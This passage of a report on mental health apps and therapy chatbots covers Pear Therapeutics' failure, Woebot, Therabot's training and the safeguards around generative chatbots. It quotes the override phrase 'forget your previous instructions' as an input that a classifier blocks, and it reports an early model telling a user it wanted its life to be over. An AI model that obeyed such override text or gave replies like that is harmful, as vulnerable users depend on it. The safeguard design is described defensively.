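The two PHQ-9 results come from people who were not otherwise in therapy. Self-guided tools brought smaller improvements among people already receiving usual care.

The 3.9-point advantage for self-guided tools is more than twice what would be expected from an effect size of 0.28. The institute's figure covers a selected set of commercial products, some of which had coaches. The institute also called a five-point fall from a person's own starting score clinically meaningful, although the comparison groups here apparently improved by about three points. Most of the studies followed people for only 6 to 12 weeks.

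The savings depend on how many people use the product. An employer that pays $2 a month for each of a million members spends $24 million a year, whether or not they open the app. For net spending to fall by $3.6 million, the app's users must use nearly $28 million less of other health care. If they stop using the app as quickly as the people in Baumel and colleagues' data, savings on that scale look doubtful. The buyer of a prescription product pays only for patients who receive it, but the developer's revenue then depends on each prescription.

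### The failure of Pear Therapeutics

Pear Therapeutics pioneered prescription digital therapeutics. It sold reSET for substance use disorder, reSET-O for opioid use disorder and Somryst for insomnia. According to Fierce Biotech's *Cut to the core*, it filed for bankruptcy in April 2023 and laid off about 170 employees, including its chief executive, Corey McCann, keeping about 15 to wind up the business. It had already cut about 85 jobs in the second half of 2022. In May a judge approved the sale of its assets to four buyers for $6.05 million, against debts of $32 million, BioWorld reported.

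Pear Therapeutics' business depended on clinicians writing prescriptions, patients filling them, and insurers paying for them. In its 2021 results, the company reported more than 14,000 prescriptions, of which patients filled about 51%. To explain its revenue to investors, it gave a hypothetical example in which insurers paid for half of the filled prescriptions, so 100 prescriptions would produce about 25 payments. Revenue for the year was $4.2 million, and the company lost $65.1 million, according to Healthcare Dive.

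McCann blamed insurers. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, he wrote that clinicians would prescribe the products and patients would use them, but insurers could refuse to pay for treatments that worked and saved money. Clinicians did write more than 45,000 prescriptions before the bankruptcy, according to a Forbes report quoted by Telehealth and Telecare Aware. But patients left nearly half of the 2021 prescriptions unfilled, which suggests that engagement was weak even before they opened the app.

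Unpaid and unfilled prescriptions don't fully explain a loss of that size. If insurers had paid for every prescription filled in 2021, revenue would have doubled to about $8.4 million, assuming the company's hypothetical payment rate was close to the real one. If patients had also filled every prescription, revenue would have doubled again to nearly $17 million. With the same costs, Pear would still have lost more than $50 million.

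Pear was spending as if it expected to grow much larger, when investors made that easy. In Vivo's *Pear Bankruptcy Filing Highlights Reimbursement Barriers for Digital Therapeutics* quotes one view that low interest rates and unbridled optimism had raised some digital health valuations well above what the underlying businesses justified. When money became harder to raise, Pear needed insurers to pay quickly, but they didn't.

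Regulation added to Pear's costs because its products, unlike wellness apps, needed trials and clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A Stanford Graduate School of Business case study, *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure* (2023), is subtitled "Paying the Trailblazer Tax". The maker of Woebot, a scripted chatbot, also cited regulation as a reason for withdrawing it in 2025. Pear's published results do not show how much of its loss came from regulatory work.

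However, Pear had already won clearance for its three products, so regulation was no longer keeping them off the market. The company still lacked a routine way to get paid, and Medicare introduced billing codes for such products only in 2025. The lack of routine payment therefore seems the best explanation for Pear's low sales, and the company seems to have run out of money mainly because it spent far more than it earned. An app that charged $2 a month for each of a million members would have earned almost six times Pear's 2021 revenue in a year, even if hardly anyone used it.

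### Apps with people behind them

Many researchers and clinicians would attribute these disappointing results mainly to apps that people use alone. Guidance raised completion in web courses, and some app programs with human support have kept most of their users. Baumel and colleagues describe a study of IntelliCare, a set of 13 small apps, in which coaches spent eight weeks encouraging people to try the ones recommended to them, and 95% of participants downloaded five or more. In another study they cite, patients with schizophrenia or related disorders had six months of coaching on three digital tools, and 96% rated the program beneficial.

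In Britain, Palmer and colleagues tested a more complete program for generalized anxiety, developed by their employer, ieso Digital Health. A clinician assessed each of the 299 participants, and an app then took them through six modules over up to nine weeks. The app's chatbot mostly chose from replies clinicians had written. Research coordinators called every two weeks and sent reminders to anyone who fell behind, and participants could ask to speak to a clinician at any time.

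About 78% of participants met the researchers' definition of engaged, and the median participant used the program for six hours over 53 days. GAD-7 scores fell by an average of 5.4 points among everyone who started, and by 7.4 points among the 169 who followed the treatment as planned (the per-protocol analysis). Palmer and colleagues compared these results with the records of similar National Health Service patients. Participants improved more than patients who were waiting for treatment, and their improvement was no worse, within a margin set by the researchers, than that of patients who had face-to-face CBT.

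The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the participants had volunteered for a digital program, so some of the benefit may come from who took part. The program also needed clinicians, who spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant. The researchers estimated that this was as little as one-eighth of the time spent in ordinary therapy, but the 1.6 hours leaves out the coordinators' regular calls, which a health service would also have to pay for.

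The chatbot may have helped too. Palmer and colleagues cite pooled evidence that automated conversation reduces dropout, even when it follows fixed rules. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Linardon and colleagues, apps with a chatbot had larger effects on depression, though chatbots were rare and those apps may have differed in other ways. But in Baumel and colleagues' records of ordinary use, the two apps with scripted chatbots, Wysa and Woebot, had usage patterns no different from the rest.

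## How does a generative chatbot differ from a scripted one?

If someone types "I failed again, what's the point" into a chatbot, a good reply depends on context the message doesn't give. "Again" might refer to a driving test the person mentioned last week, and "what's the point" may mean giving up on the test or be a first hint of suicidal thoughts. Chatbots have handled messages like this by matching patterns, by following a script and, most recently, by composing a new reply.

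### ELIZA and pattern matching

MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a scripted chatbot, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a therapist who mostly turns a patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum chose this style because it requires almost no knowledge of the world.

ELIZA scanned each message for keywords and picked the highest-ranked one. Rules attached to that keyword split the sentence into pieces, swapped "I" for "you" and "my" for "your", and fitted the pieces into a template. In the example, the keyword is "I". Once ELIZA had found a keyword, it ignored everything after the next comma, so it would drop "what's the point" and might reply "You say you failed again". If a message contained no keyword, the program used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

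The reply sounds attentive, and the user may well go on to explain. But ELIZA would have treated "I moved house again" the same way. It could not connect "again" to a driving test, notice danger or offer treatment.

### A script written in advance

Woebot, which Alison Darcy and colleagues launched in 2017, kept ELIZA's chat format and added cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT). Darcy's team had also tried games and immersive video, but something more like ELIZA worked best, according to the podcast *The TED AI Show*.

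*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes a scripted chatbot called Woebot. Woebot began each conversation by asking what was going on in the user's life and about their mood, which they could report with a word or an emoji. It then followed a decision tree, a set of prewritten messages linked by choices. Users mostly picked from suggested answers, but they could also type freely, and at certain points software analyzed what they typed to decide which message came next. Woebot taught CBT ideas through short videos and word games, asked users to set a goal and later checked on it, and sent a weekly chart of their moods. On the first day it described itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person.

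A chatbot of this kind might classify the example message as low mood, send a sympathetic line written for that category, and offer an exercise on the thought "I always fail". CBT calls this thought overgeneralization, or treating one setback as a permanent pattern. ELIZA could do much less, since the exercise is a recognized part of treatment. But the chatbot would ask what the user meant by "what's the point" only if a writer had foreseen such a remark and the software recognized it. If the classifier chose the wrong branch, the user might get a cheerful message about motivation.

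Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth who worked on scripted chatbots before turning to generative ones, compares the scripted ones to a cable company's telephone menu in Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*. A scripted chatbot produces only sentences its developers intended, but they have to anticipate every route a conversation might take. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* that participants in several studies found such chatbots repetitive and poor at handling open-ended messages.

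Clinicians can read every message in a scripted chatbot before release, but not every conversation the script allows. Ten consecutive choices with four options each create more than a million paths, and a message that reads well on its own can still appear at the wrong point in a conversation.

### Woebot's trial and closure

The 2017 trial recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through social media. The researchers randomly assigned 34 of them to Woebot and 36 to an e-book on depression in college students from the National Institute of Mental Health. After about two weeks, the average PHQ-9 score was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group, a standardized effect size of 0.44. Anxiety scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

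Students in the Woebot group checked in about 12 times in the two weeks, and many liked it. Some called it "he" or "a friend", although the company had deliberately chosen a robotic name. When asked for the worst thing about it, ten participants said it misunderstood them or could not handle unexpected answers, and four described conversations that looped.

The trial is weak evidence that conversation itself helps. The e-book did not teach CBT, so the benefit could have come from the CBT lessons rather than the chat format. Dropout was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. With about 35 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and significant results from trials this small tend to overstate the benefit. The trial did not follow participants beyond the two weeks,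 and Darcy, a co-author, founded the company behind Woebot.

Woebot Health raised $8 million in 2018. In 2021 the FDA gave the company's product for postpartum depression a Breakthrough Device Designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation gives a company more help and a faster review, but does not allow it to sell the product. According to a Woebot Health brochure (2024), the chatbot had reached 1.5 million people by October 2024. The brochure still described the chatbot's approach as rule-based "as opposed to Generative AI".

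In April 2025 the company announced that it would close the app on June 30. Darcy gave two reasons to Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. The first was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization (permission to sell a medical device for a stated use), which had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The second was that the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy argued that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it. A team of nine stayed on to build something new that would not need FDA review.

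These reasons better explain why the company gave up on selling Woebot as a treatment than why it closed the existing app, which had run for eight years without marketing authorization. Competition probably mattered too, since by 2025 anyone could have a much freer conversation with ChatGPT at no cost. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, attribute the closure to both regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for more adaptive systems.

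By contrast, Wysa, another early scripted chatbot, now uses generative AI in what its maker calls "a deterministic framework". This suggests that fixed rules still control the course of the conversation while a language model supplies some of the wording.

### Composing a reply word by word

A language model has no list of replies to choose from. Its input is a single text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A mechanism called self-attention then calculates how strongly each token relates to the others, as Bucher (2025) explains in *It's Not Only Attention We Need*. Self-attention can link "again" to the driving test if the test appears earlier in the conversation.

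The model then assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "I'm sorry the", for example, "test" might have a probability of 60% and "exam" 15%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The reply might be "I'm sorry the test went badly again, especially after all that practice. When you ask what's the point, do you mean the driving, or does everything feel that way?"

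No one writes a generative chatbot's replies in advance, and the same message may produce a different reply tomorrow. If the software picks the most likely token 90% of the time, the chance that it does so for every token in a 50-token reply is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. Developers can make replies more repeatable by setting the software to always choose the most likely token, but a small change in the user's wording can still lead to a different answer.

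The same process can produce a poor reply that is just as fluent. A model might answer the example with five tips for passing a driving test, or agree that there is no point. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), a team at Woebot Health, note in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* that developers train most models to give helpful, direct answers. This works for a travel itinerary, but a therapist often tries to help patients reach their own conclusions.

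### A general-purpose model with instructions

The simplest way to build a therapy chatbot is to give an existing model written instructions, such as to act as a CBT therapist and to ask about safety if the user sounds hopeless. This takes an afternoon and needs no training data, but the instructions only make some replies more likely than others and don't rule any out.

Developers can also give the model reference material. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a set of documents for passages similar in meaning to the user's message and adds them to the model's input. In the example, it might find a page on hopelessness from a CBT manual or one on preparing for exams.

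Jacobson considers instructions alone the most common approach and probably the least effective at producing evidence-based replies, but he is not neutral, because his Dartmouth team developed Therabot with a competing method. Golden and Aboujaoude cite tests in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts. Licensed therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the same prompts.

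Another company often supplies the foundation model, the language model underlying the chatbot, and that model can also change without the developer's involvement. Stephanie Hepburn, who edits the online publication CrisisTalk, tested general-purpose chatbots months apart and found that the phrases that triggered their safety responses had changed.

### Training on expert-written dialogues

Jacobson's team at Dartmouth took a second approach with Therabot, which it began developing in 2019. The researchers fine-tuned existing models, continuing their training on a smaller set of chosen examples. This adjusts the models' internal numbers, or weights, so that replies like those in the examples become more likely.

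Choosing the training examples was the hardest part, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). The first version was trained on online peer-support groups, where the researchers hoped it would pick up comforting language. When the researchers typed that they felt depressed, it replied that it did not want to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The next version, trained on transcripts of educational psychotherapy videos, answered the same message with "Mm hmm, go on" and usually traced the user's problems to a parent by the fifth question.

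Both failures occur because a model trained on a type of text produces more of what is common in that text. People in support groups often describe their own despair, and therapists on film spend much of their time encouraging the patient to continue. A transcript records what the therapist did but not why.

The team therefore wrote its own examples, pairing imagined situations with replies based on evidence-based treatment. The writing took three years and more than 100 people, who spent about 100,000 hours on the whole project. Jacobson told The Daily Beast, for its article *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, that at one stage about nine in ten of Therabot's replies were clinically appropriate and one in ten was "weird". The version in the 2024 trial ran on two openly available models, Falcon and Llama 2. Jacobson argues that training each new model on the same dialogues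 keeps its behavior fairly stable.

*Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) provides some independent support for the method. The researchers trained three small models on CBT dialogues and compared them with versions that had only general training. The CBT versions scored an average of 11 points higher on an adapted scale of therapists' skill, but the conversations were simulated and another language model scored them. The CBT versions were also weak at sticking to an agenda, exploring a problem in depth and staying coherent in long conversations.

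Therabot's training would make it more likely to answer the example message with a question about the user's feelings than with a list of driving tips. Separate classifiers estimate risk and distinguish a clear intention to die from thoughts of death without intent. If they detect serious risk, the app flashes a red button that directs the user to emergency and crisis lines, and the software pages the research team. The chatbot continues the conversation because Jacobson does not want to withdraw what may be the only help a person in crisis is willing to use.

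Fine-tuning makes bad replies rarer but doesn't prevent them, so the researchers monitored every message in the trial. Golden and Aboujaoude, like The Star, write that staff reviewed replies before users saw them, while National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes review after sending. The second account seems more likely to be right, because it reports that staff contacted participants to correct 13 inappropriate replies, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had stopped those replies before sending. Participants sent about 27,500 messages, so if Therabot answered each one, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns.

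### A model wrapped in checks

A third approach treats the model as one component and surrounds it with software that controls what goes in and what comes out. Campellone and colleagues built a generative version of Woebot this way and tested it in October 2023. The example message would have passed through these steps:

1. A classifier looked for language suggesting danger. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the user got the option to see a list of helplines.
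2. A second classifier checked whether the message was on topic. It redirected gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions".
3. The software placed the message in a prompt with strict rules, which included not diagnosing, not giving medical advice and not repeating offensive language.
4. The software checked the draft reply for the required format and for banned words. A filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, screened both the prompt and the reply for harmful content.

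The first step depends heavily on how concerning language is defined. The classifier's training labels defined it as a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to recent action. "What's the point" expresses no clear intent, so the classifier would probably have passed it to the model as an ordinary message. A broader definition would identify more people in danger, but it would also send helpline numbers to many who were only fed up about something like a driving test.

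The company randomly assigned 160 adults to the generative version or a scripted one for two weeks. Both had the same limited features, mainly an exercise in challenging negative thoughts and a gratitude journal.

| | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| User's problem captured correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Satisfaction (maximum 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
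| Bond with the chatbot at the end (maximum 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Messages exchanged | 267 | 342 |

The generative version was much better at reflecting a problem back to the user, an ability that ELIZA only imitated. But users were no more satisfied with it and felt no closer to it. Many may not have noticed a difference. Only 34% of those with the scripted version guessed correctly which one they had, compared with 66% in the generative group, as one would expect if about two-thirds of each group assumed theirs was generative. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, did not compare symptoms and tightly constrained the model, so it may understate what freer conversation adds.

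Staff later read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules, though a few were odd. When a user mentioned only being hungover, the reply suggested that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". That sentence contains no banned words, diagnosis or medical advice, and the checks could only enforce a list of prohibitions, so they had no way to catch a reply that was merely unwise.

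Limbic, a British company that makes chatbots for mental health services, adds a clinical judgment to a similar sequence. Its software screens the incoming message, infers the patient's state and constrains the prompt accordingly. It then checks the draft reply and alerts a clinician if there are signs of danger. For the example message, it might infer hopelessness after repeated setbacks, and the prompt might then require a question about safety before any exercise. The design still depends on the inference being right and a clinician being available to respond to the alert.

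### What flexibility costs

These designs trade different amounts of control for conversation that fits the person. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the Therabot trial, describes patients taking the chatbot along as they face a feared situation between therapy sessions. In the trial, participants wrote to it in the middle of the night about insomnia and asked it for advice just before events that made them anxious. Scriptwriters could prepare for some of these moments, but not for every combination of fear, place and earlier conversation.

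Developers can read every reply a scripted chatbot will give before release, but they can't do this with a generative one. Adding generative features to a scripted product can therefore remove that safeguard for existing users, as happened with Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. Developers can only test a sample of generated replies and estimate how often the rest will go wrong. Woebot Health found no failures in 2,207 replies, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 700. Trial participants received about 27 generated replies each. If all 1.5 million people who had used Woebot by late 2024 had received as many, a rate of one in 700 would mean more than 50,000 replies that broke the rules.

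Staff would catch most such replies if they read every message, but this would bring back the shortage of human time that chatbots are meant to relieve. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Heinz said after the Therabot trial that no generative system was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Jacobson plans to keep some human oversight in later trials but rely more on the risk classifiers, because a system cannot reach many more patients if people have to check everything.

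## How did people, companies and clinics take up generative chatbots?

While Dartmouth researchers were still checking Therabot's messages by hand, millions of people were already discussing their worries with ChatGPT and similar products, which no one had designed for that purpose. Clinicians and makers of mental health software followed. Regulators have been slower. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress.

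### From a few students to one in five young people

Using chatbots for mental health support was rare at first. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey from early 2024 in which 5% of 428 American students had used one this way. In the paper's own sample of first-year applied psychology students, 40% had, though psychology students may be unusually interested in the subject.

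GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That matches the 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed 1,009 members of a nationally representative panel in November 2025 and asked whether they had ever sought a chatbot's advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Most users (63.3%) had told no one about it.

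The same team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, put the share at 13.1%, using slightly different wording. Regular use does not seem to have grown. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of users sought advice at least monthly, or 8.6% of all young people. In the later one, 42.8% of users did, or 8.2% of all young people. The increase therefore seems to have come from people who asked a chatbot for such advice less than once a month.

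### Three answers for adults

Three American surveys, taken within about four months of each other, estimated that 10%, 16% and 35% of adults use chatbots this way (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026; KFF, 2026; Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 2026).

| Survey | Date | Sample | Use it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
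| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US adults | Ever using chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults, nationally representative | Seeking mental health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| Ueda and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, from a commercial online panel | Using AI in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns | 35% |

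Younger adults use chatbots for mental health more than older ones. In KFF's poll, 28% of people aged 18 to 29 did so, compared with 8% of those aged 50 and over. Use was also higher among people without health insurance (30%) than among those with it (14%). The two gaps overlap, since young adults are more likely to be uninsured.

Age does not explain why Ueda and colleagues' figure is so high. KFF found 28% among people under 30 and 18% among those aged 30 to 49, even over a whole year. Ueda and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent the country. People who answer online surveys for money probably use new software more than most, although the invitation did not mention AI.

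### Why the estimates differ

In *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026) found published estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users. The 3% appears to come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, but Anthropic counted conversations, not people. The 70% appears to come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers, but only 12% of them reported using AI for emotional or mental health support.

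*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower range of 24% to 48.7% of users. The lower figure matches *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, where it is a share of all US adults surveyed, including those who never use chatbots. The upper figure matches a February 2025 survey of 499 Americans with a mental health condition, where it is a share of only those who already used language models. If half of all adults use chatbots, 24% of adults is 48% of chatbot users, so the two figures could reflect similar levels of use.

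*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had sought help from it with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

Survey results also depend on wording. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curbside Chatbots* that most surveys count talking through a crisis, reading about a condition and chatting for company as the same thing. British surveys show how much this can change the result. In a late-2025 survey of 2,000 people, reported in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, the figure was 37%. Yet only about 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" in a given week, according to an estimate cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).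 The broadest wording, emotional or mental well-being, produced the highest figure, 54%, in a ten-country survey cited in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*.

AI bots may have written some of the answers. Bodner and colleagues cite research suggesting that bots write 30% to 50% of responses to online surveys like many of those they collected. The 14 polls in their review that did not report verifying who was answering averaged 35.8%. The five that did averaged 19%, though they also differed in other ways.

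One estimate is that about 27% of AI users have used it for mental health support. This is only a rough guide because it averages surveys of different groups, some reporting a share of all adults and others a share of AI users. For American adults as a whole, KFF's 16% is probably the best single figure, because the sample was representative and the question covered a specific period.

### What AI companies have counted

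In 2025 Anthropic classified 4.5 million conversations with Claude and found that 2.9% were "affective", a category that included counseling, coaching, companionship and relationship advice.

This is compatible with the surveys. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations a month with a chatbot, and 30 of them use one of the ten to talk about how they feel. A survey would find that 30% of users seek emotional support, while the company would find 30 such conversations out of 1,000, or 3%.

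According to Diel and colleagues, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe mental distress, including suicidal thoughts and delusions. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI's own classifiers recognize such signs. Even this small share of users is a very large clinical population. Treating a million people in a year would take 10,000 therapists with about 100 patients each.

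### Why people turn to a chatbot

In a KFF survey of people who had used AI for physical or mental health information, the most common reason was speed, with 65% saying that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. About 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 38% of users under 30.

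Interviews help explain these answers. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain who had been diagnosed with conditions such as depression or anxiety and used chatbots for support. One woman had asked for help during a family conflict and learned that she would wait four months or more. Others wrote to a chatbot late at night or at the start of a panic attack, when no one else was available.

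Eleven of the 20 described the chatbot as somewhere to talk without being judged. One man told ChatGPT things he had deliberately withheld from his therapist. Another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot than with a doctor. Several, including a man whose father had cancer, did not want to burden people close to them. The same worry appears in the title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who use chatbots.

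Some participants also liked setting the pace. They could take time to find the right words, avoid a subject or ask for five things to do that week. A therapist might not allow this, sometimes for good reason, because treatment can depend on returning to a subject the patient would rather avoid.

American users gave similar reasons. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 of them in 2024, and they often found chatbots more accessible and less intimidating than professional care. Many wrongly believed that therapists' privacy rules also protected these conversations, which may have made them more willing to confide.

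### Limits, and people who leave

Purohit and Heuer's participants, many of whom had been in therapy, thought chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma, suicidal thoughts or complicated social problems. In Ueda and colleagues' larger survey, however, people who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. Heavy users made up 5.5% of respondents and included people who used AI this way every day.

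People who dislike chatbots often find the replies generic, robotic and impersonal, according to the research reviewed in *A bridge, not a destination*. *The ChatGPT Effect* analyzed posts users wrote after ChatGPT's release and counted 315 mentions of benefits and 199 of problems. Emotional support was the most common benefit. Of the problems, 46% concerned adverse effects, 21% a lack of depth or emotional connection, and 12% overreliance on the chatbot.

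Very little research follows people who stop using chatbots. Interview studies recruit current users, so they mostly miss people who quit, including those who gave up after a couple of disappointing tries. Purohit and Heuer asked about use in the past week, and Kwesi and colleagues required use at least once a month.

Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that Americans were more likely to think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. Younger adults, the heaviest users, were also largely pessimistic. In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it to be reliable on the subject, compared with 16% of those who had not.

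Chatbots seem to replace professional care for some people and accompany it for others. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents who had both seen a professional and used AI for support said they now saw professionals less often. But young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to ask a chatbot. In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a professional.

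### Companies follow their users

Before ChatGPT, nearly all mental health chatbots were scripted. Their makers then had to compete with a free product that could talk about anything. Some, like Wysa, added generative AI, while Woebot's maker closed its app.

New companies have used generative models from the start. GAO describes purpose-built chatbots that teach people about mental health, guide them through exercises or support them between therapy sessions. Two companies advertise an FDA designation for faster review, like the one Woebot's maker once held. Other companies say they have run or are running randomized trials.

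In a December 2025 commentary in JMIR Mental Health, Torous and Cipriani note that one company with a model made specifically for therapy tells people in crisis that they may not use its service. This limits the company's risk, but people in crisis can still open a general-purpose chatbot.

Large AI companies have meanwhile moved toward health care. OpenAI added safeguards for distressed users to ChatGPT in October 2025, after reports of deaths and the first lawsuits. KFF found that by early 2026 several large technology companies had launched health products that let people upload their medical records. These companies did not have to persuade anyone to install a mental health product, because people already used their chatbots for other reasons, such as searching for information. Pew found that 42% of American adults use chatbots for that purpose.

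### Note-taking software in the therapy room

Clinicians mostly use generative AI in their sessions through software that writes their notes. An AI scribe records the conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a clinical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Torous and Cipriani write that many clinicians now allow this, and that no other health technology except the computerized medical record has had such an opportunity.

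Clinicians accepted AI scribes more readily than apps, likely because a scribe takes over paperwork without requiring them to change the treatment, and the patient has nothing to install or remember. An app gives both clinicians and patients extra work. The drawback of scribes is that patients may speak less freely when software is recording.

Counts of clinical use are rough. *Perceptions and Ethical Concerns Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of mental health workers in two US states, found that 39.6% used AI-assisted systems in their practice, a category that includes tools other than scribes. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had some formal exposure to AI or training in it, so they may have been more willing than their colleagues to use it.

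Some clinicians also ask general-purpose chatbots for advice. Flathers and colleagues gave 41 language models the same 19 cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models often answered clinicians the way a consulting colleague would, while giving relatives and patients simpler and more cautious advice. When asked to recommend an app, they named Headspace and Calm in all 19 cases, including one of ordinary stress that called for no treatment. Chatbots may therefore send new users to these older apps even when they don't need one.

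Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI in therapy sessions (eMarketer, *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions*). This is consistent with most young users telling no one about their chatbot use, because a psychologist with dozens of patients would be counted even if only one had mentioned AI.

### Does adoption make AI a treatment?

Torous and Cipriani argue in their commentary that AI has already succeeded where apps and virtual reality fell short, because patients and clinicians took it up in large numbers, often without anyone marketing it to them for mental health. They also argue that this uptake is not enough to change care.

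Health services cannot easily prescribe generative chatbots, even if many of their patients already use them. The field has no agreed standard for assessing the benefits and risks of these tools, and AI companies have begun to propose their own. Headline results can mislead. For example, Microsoft announced that its models were four times better than clinicians at diagnosis, but the clinicians in the comparison could not search the internet or consult colleagues. As of August 2025, no company would accept medical or legal responsibility for a chatbot's treatment of a person with a mental illness.

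Torous and Cipriani are still optimistic in their commentary. They suggest that a chatbot would be impressive if talking to it helped people, even if it did no better than a digital placebo, such as a chatbot that only discusses the weather. They also question whether CBT, which psychologists developed for human therapists, is the best treatment for a chatbot to deliver.

The evidence that people have adopted generative chatbots for mental health support is stronger for reach than for lasting use. Apps also reached many people, most of whom soon stopped using them. Kwesi and colleagues cite a 2021 national survey in which 22% of American adults had already used a chatbot advertised for mental health, when almost all such chatbots were scripted. Surveys that ask whether someone has ever used a generative chatbot for support cannot show whether they kept doing so, and there are no retention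 curves for emotional conversations with ChatGPT comparable to those for apps. One advantage of general-purpose chatbots is that a person who stops using one for support may still open it for work and can return to it for support at any time.

Torous and Cipriani expect the technology itself to become cheap, as AI scribes already have, with some companies giving them away. They think the value will then lie in showing that a tool works for patients and in fitting it into clinical care.

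## Can a chatbot assess large numbers of people reliably?

Before treatment can start, a clinic has to find out what is wrong and how urgent it is, which takes up much of its time. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) cites research that services in NHS Talking Therapies, the National Health Service program for anxiety and depression in England, spend up to 25% of their annual budget on clinical assessments. A chatbot that did part of this work could give clinicians more time for treatment, even if it treated no one itself.

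Assessment covers several tasks. Screening picks out people who may have a disorder from a larger group, most of whom usually don't have one. A severity score places a person on a scale. A diagnosis names the disorder and rules out others that look similar. Risk assessment means judging whether the person may come to harm, for example through suicide or a violent partner. Monitoring repeats some of these measurements to see whether the person is getting better or worse.

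### From forms to conversation

Apps mostly handle these tasks with fixed questionnaires. The last question on the PHQ-9 is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so an app can show a helpline number to anyone who reports them. With a fixed form, everyone answers the same questions, and the same answers always produce the same score. But the form doesn't allow follow-up questions about the cause, and someone who scores 12 may have depression, a recent bereavement or bipolar disorder, which needs different treatment from depression.

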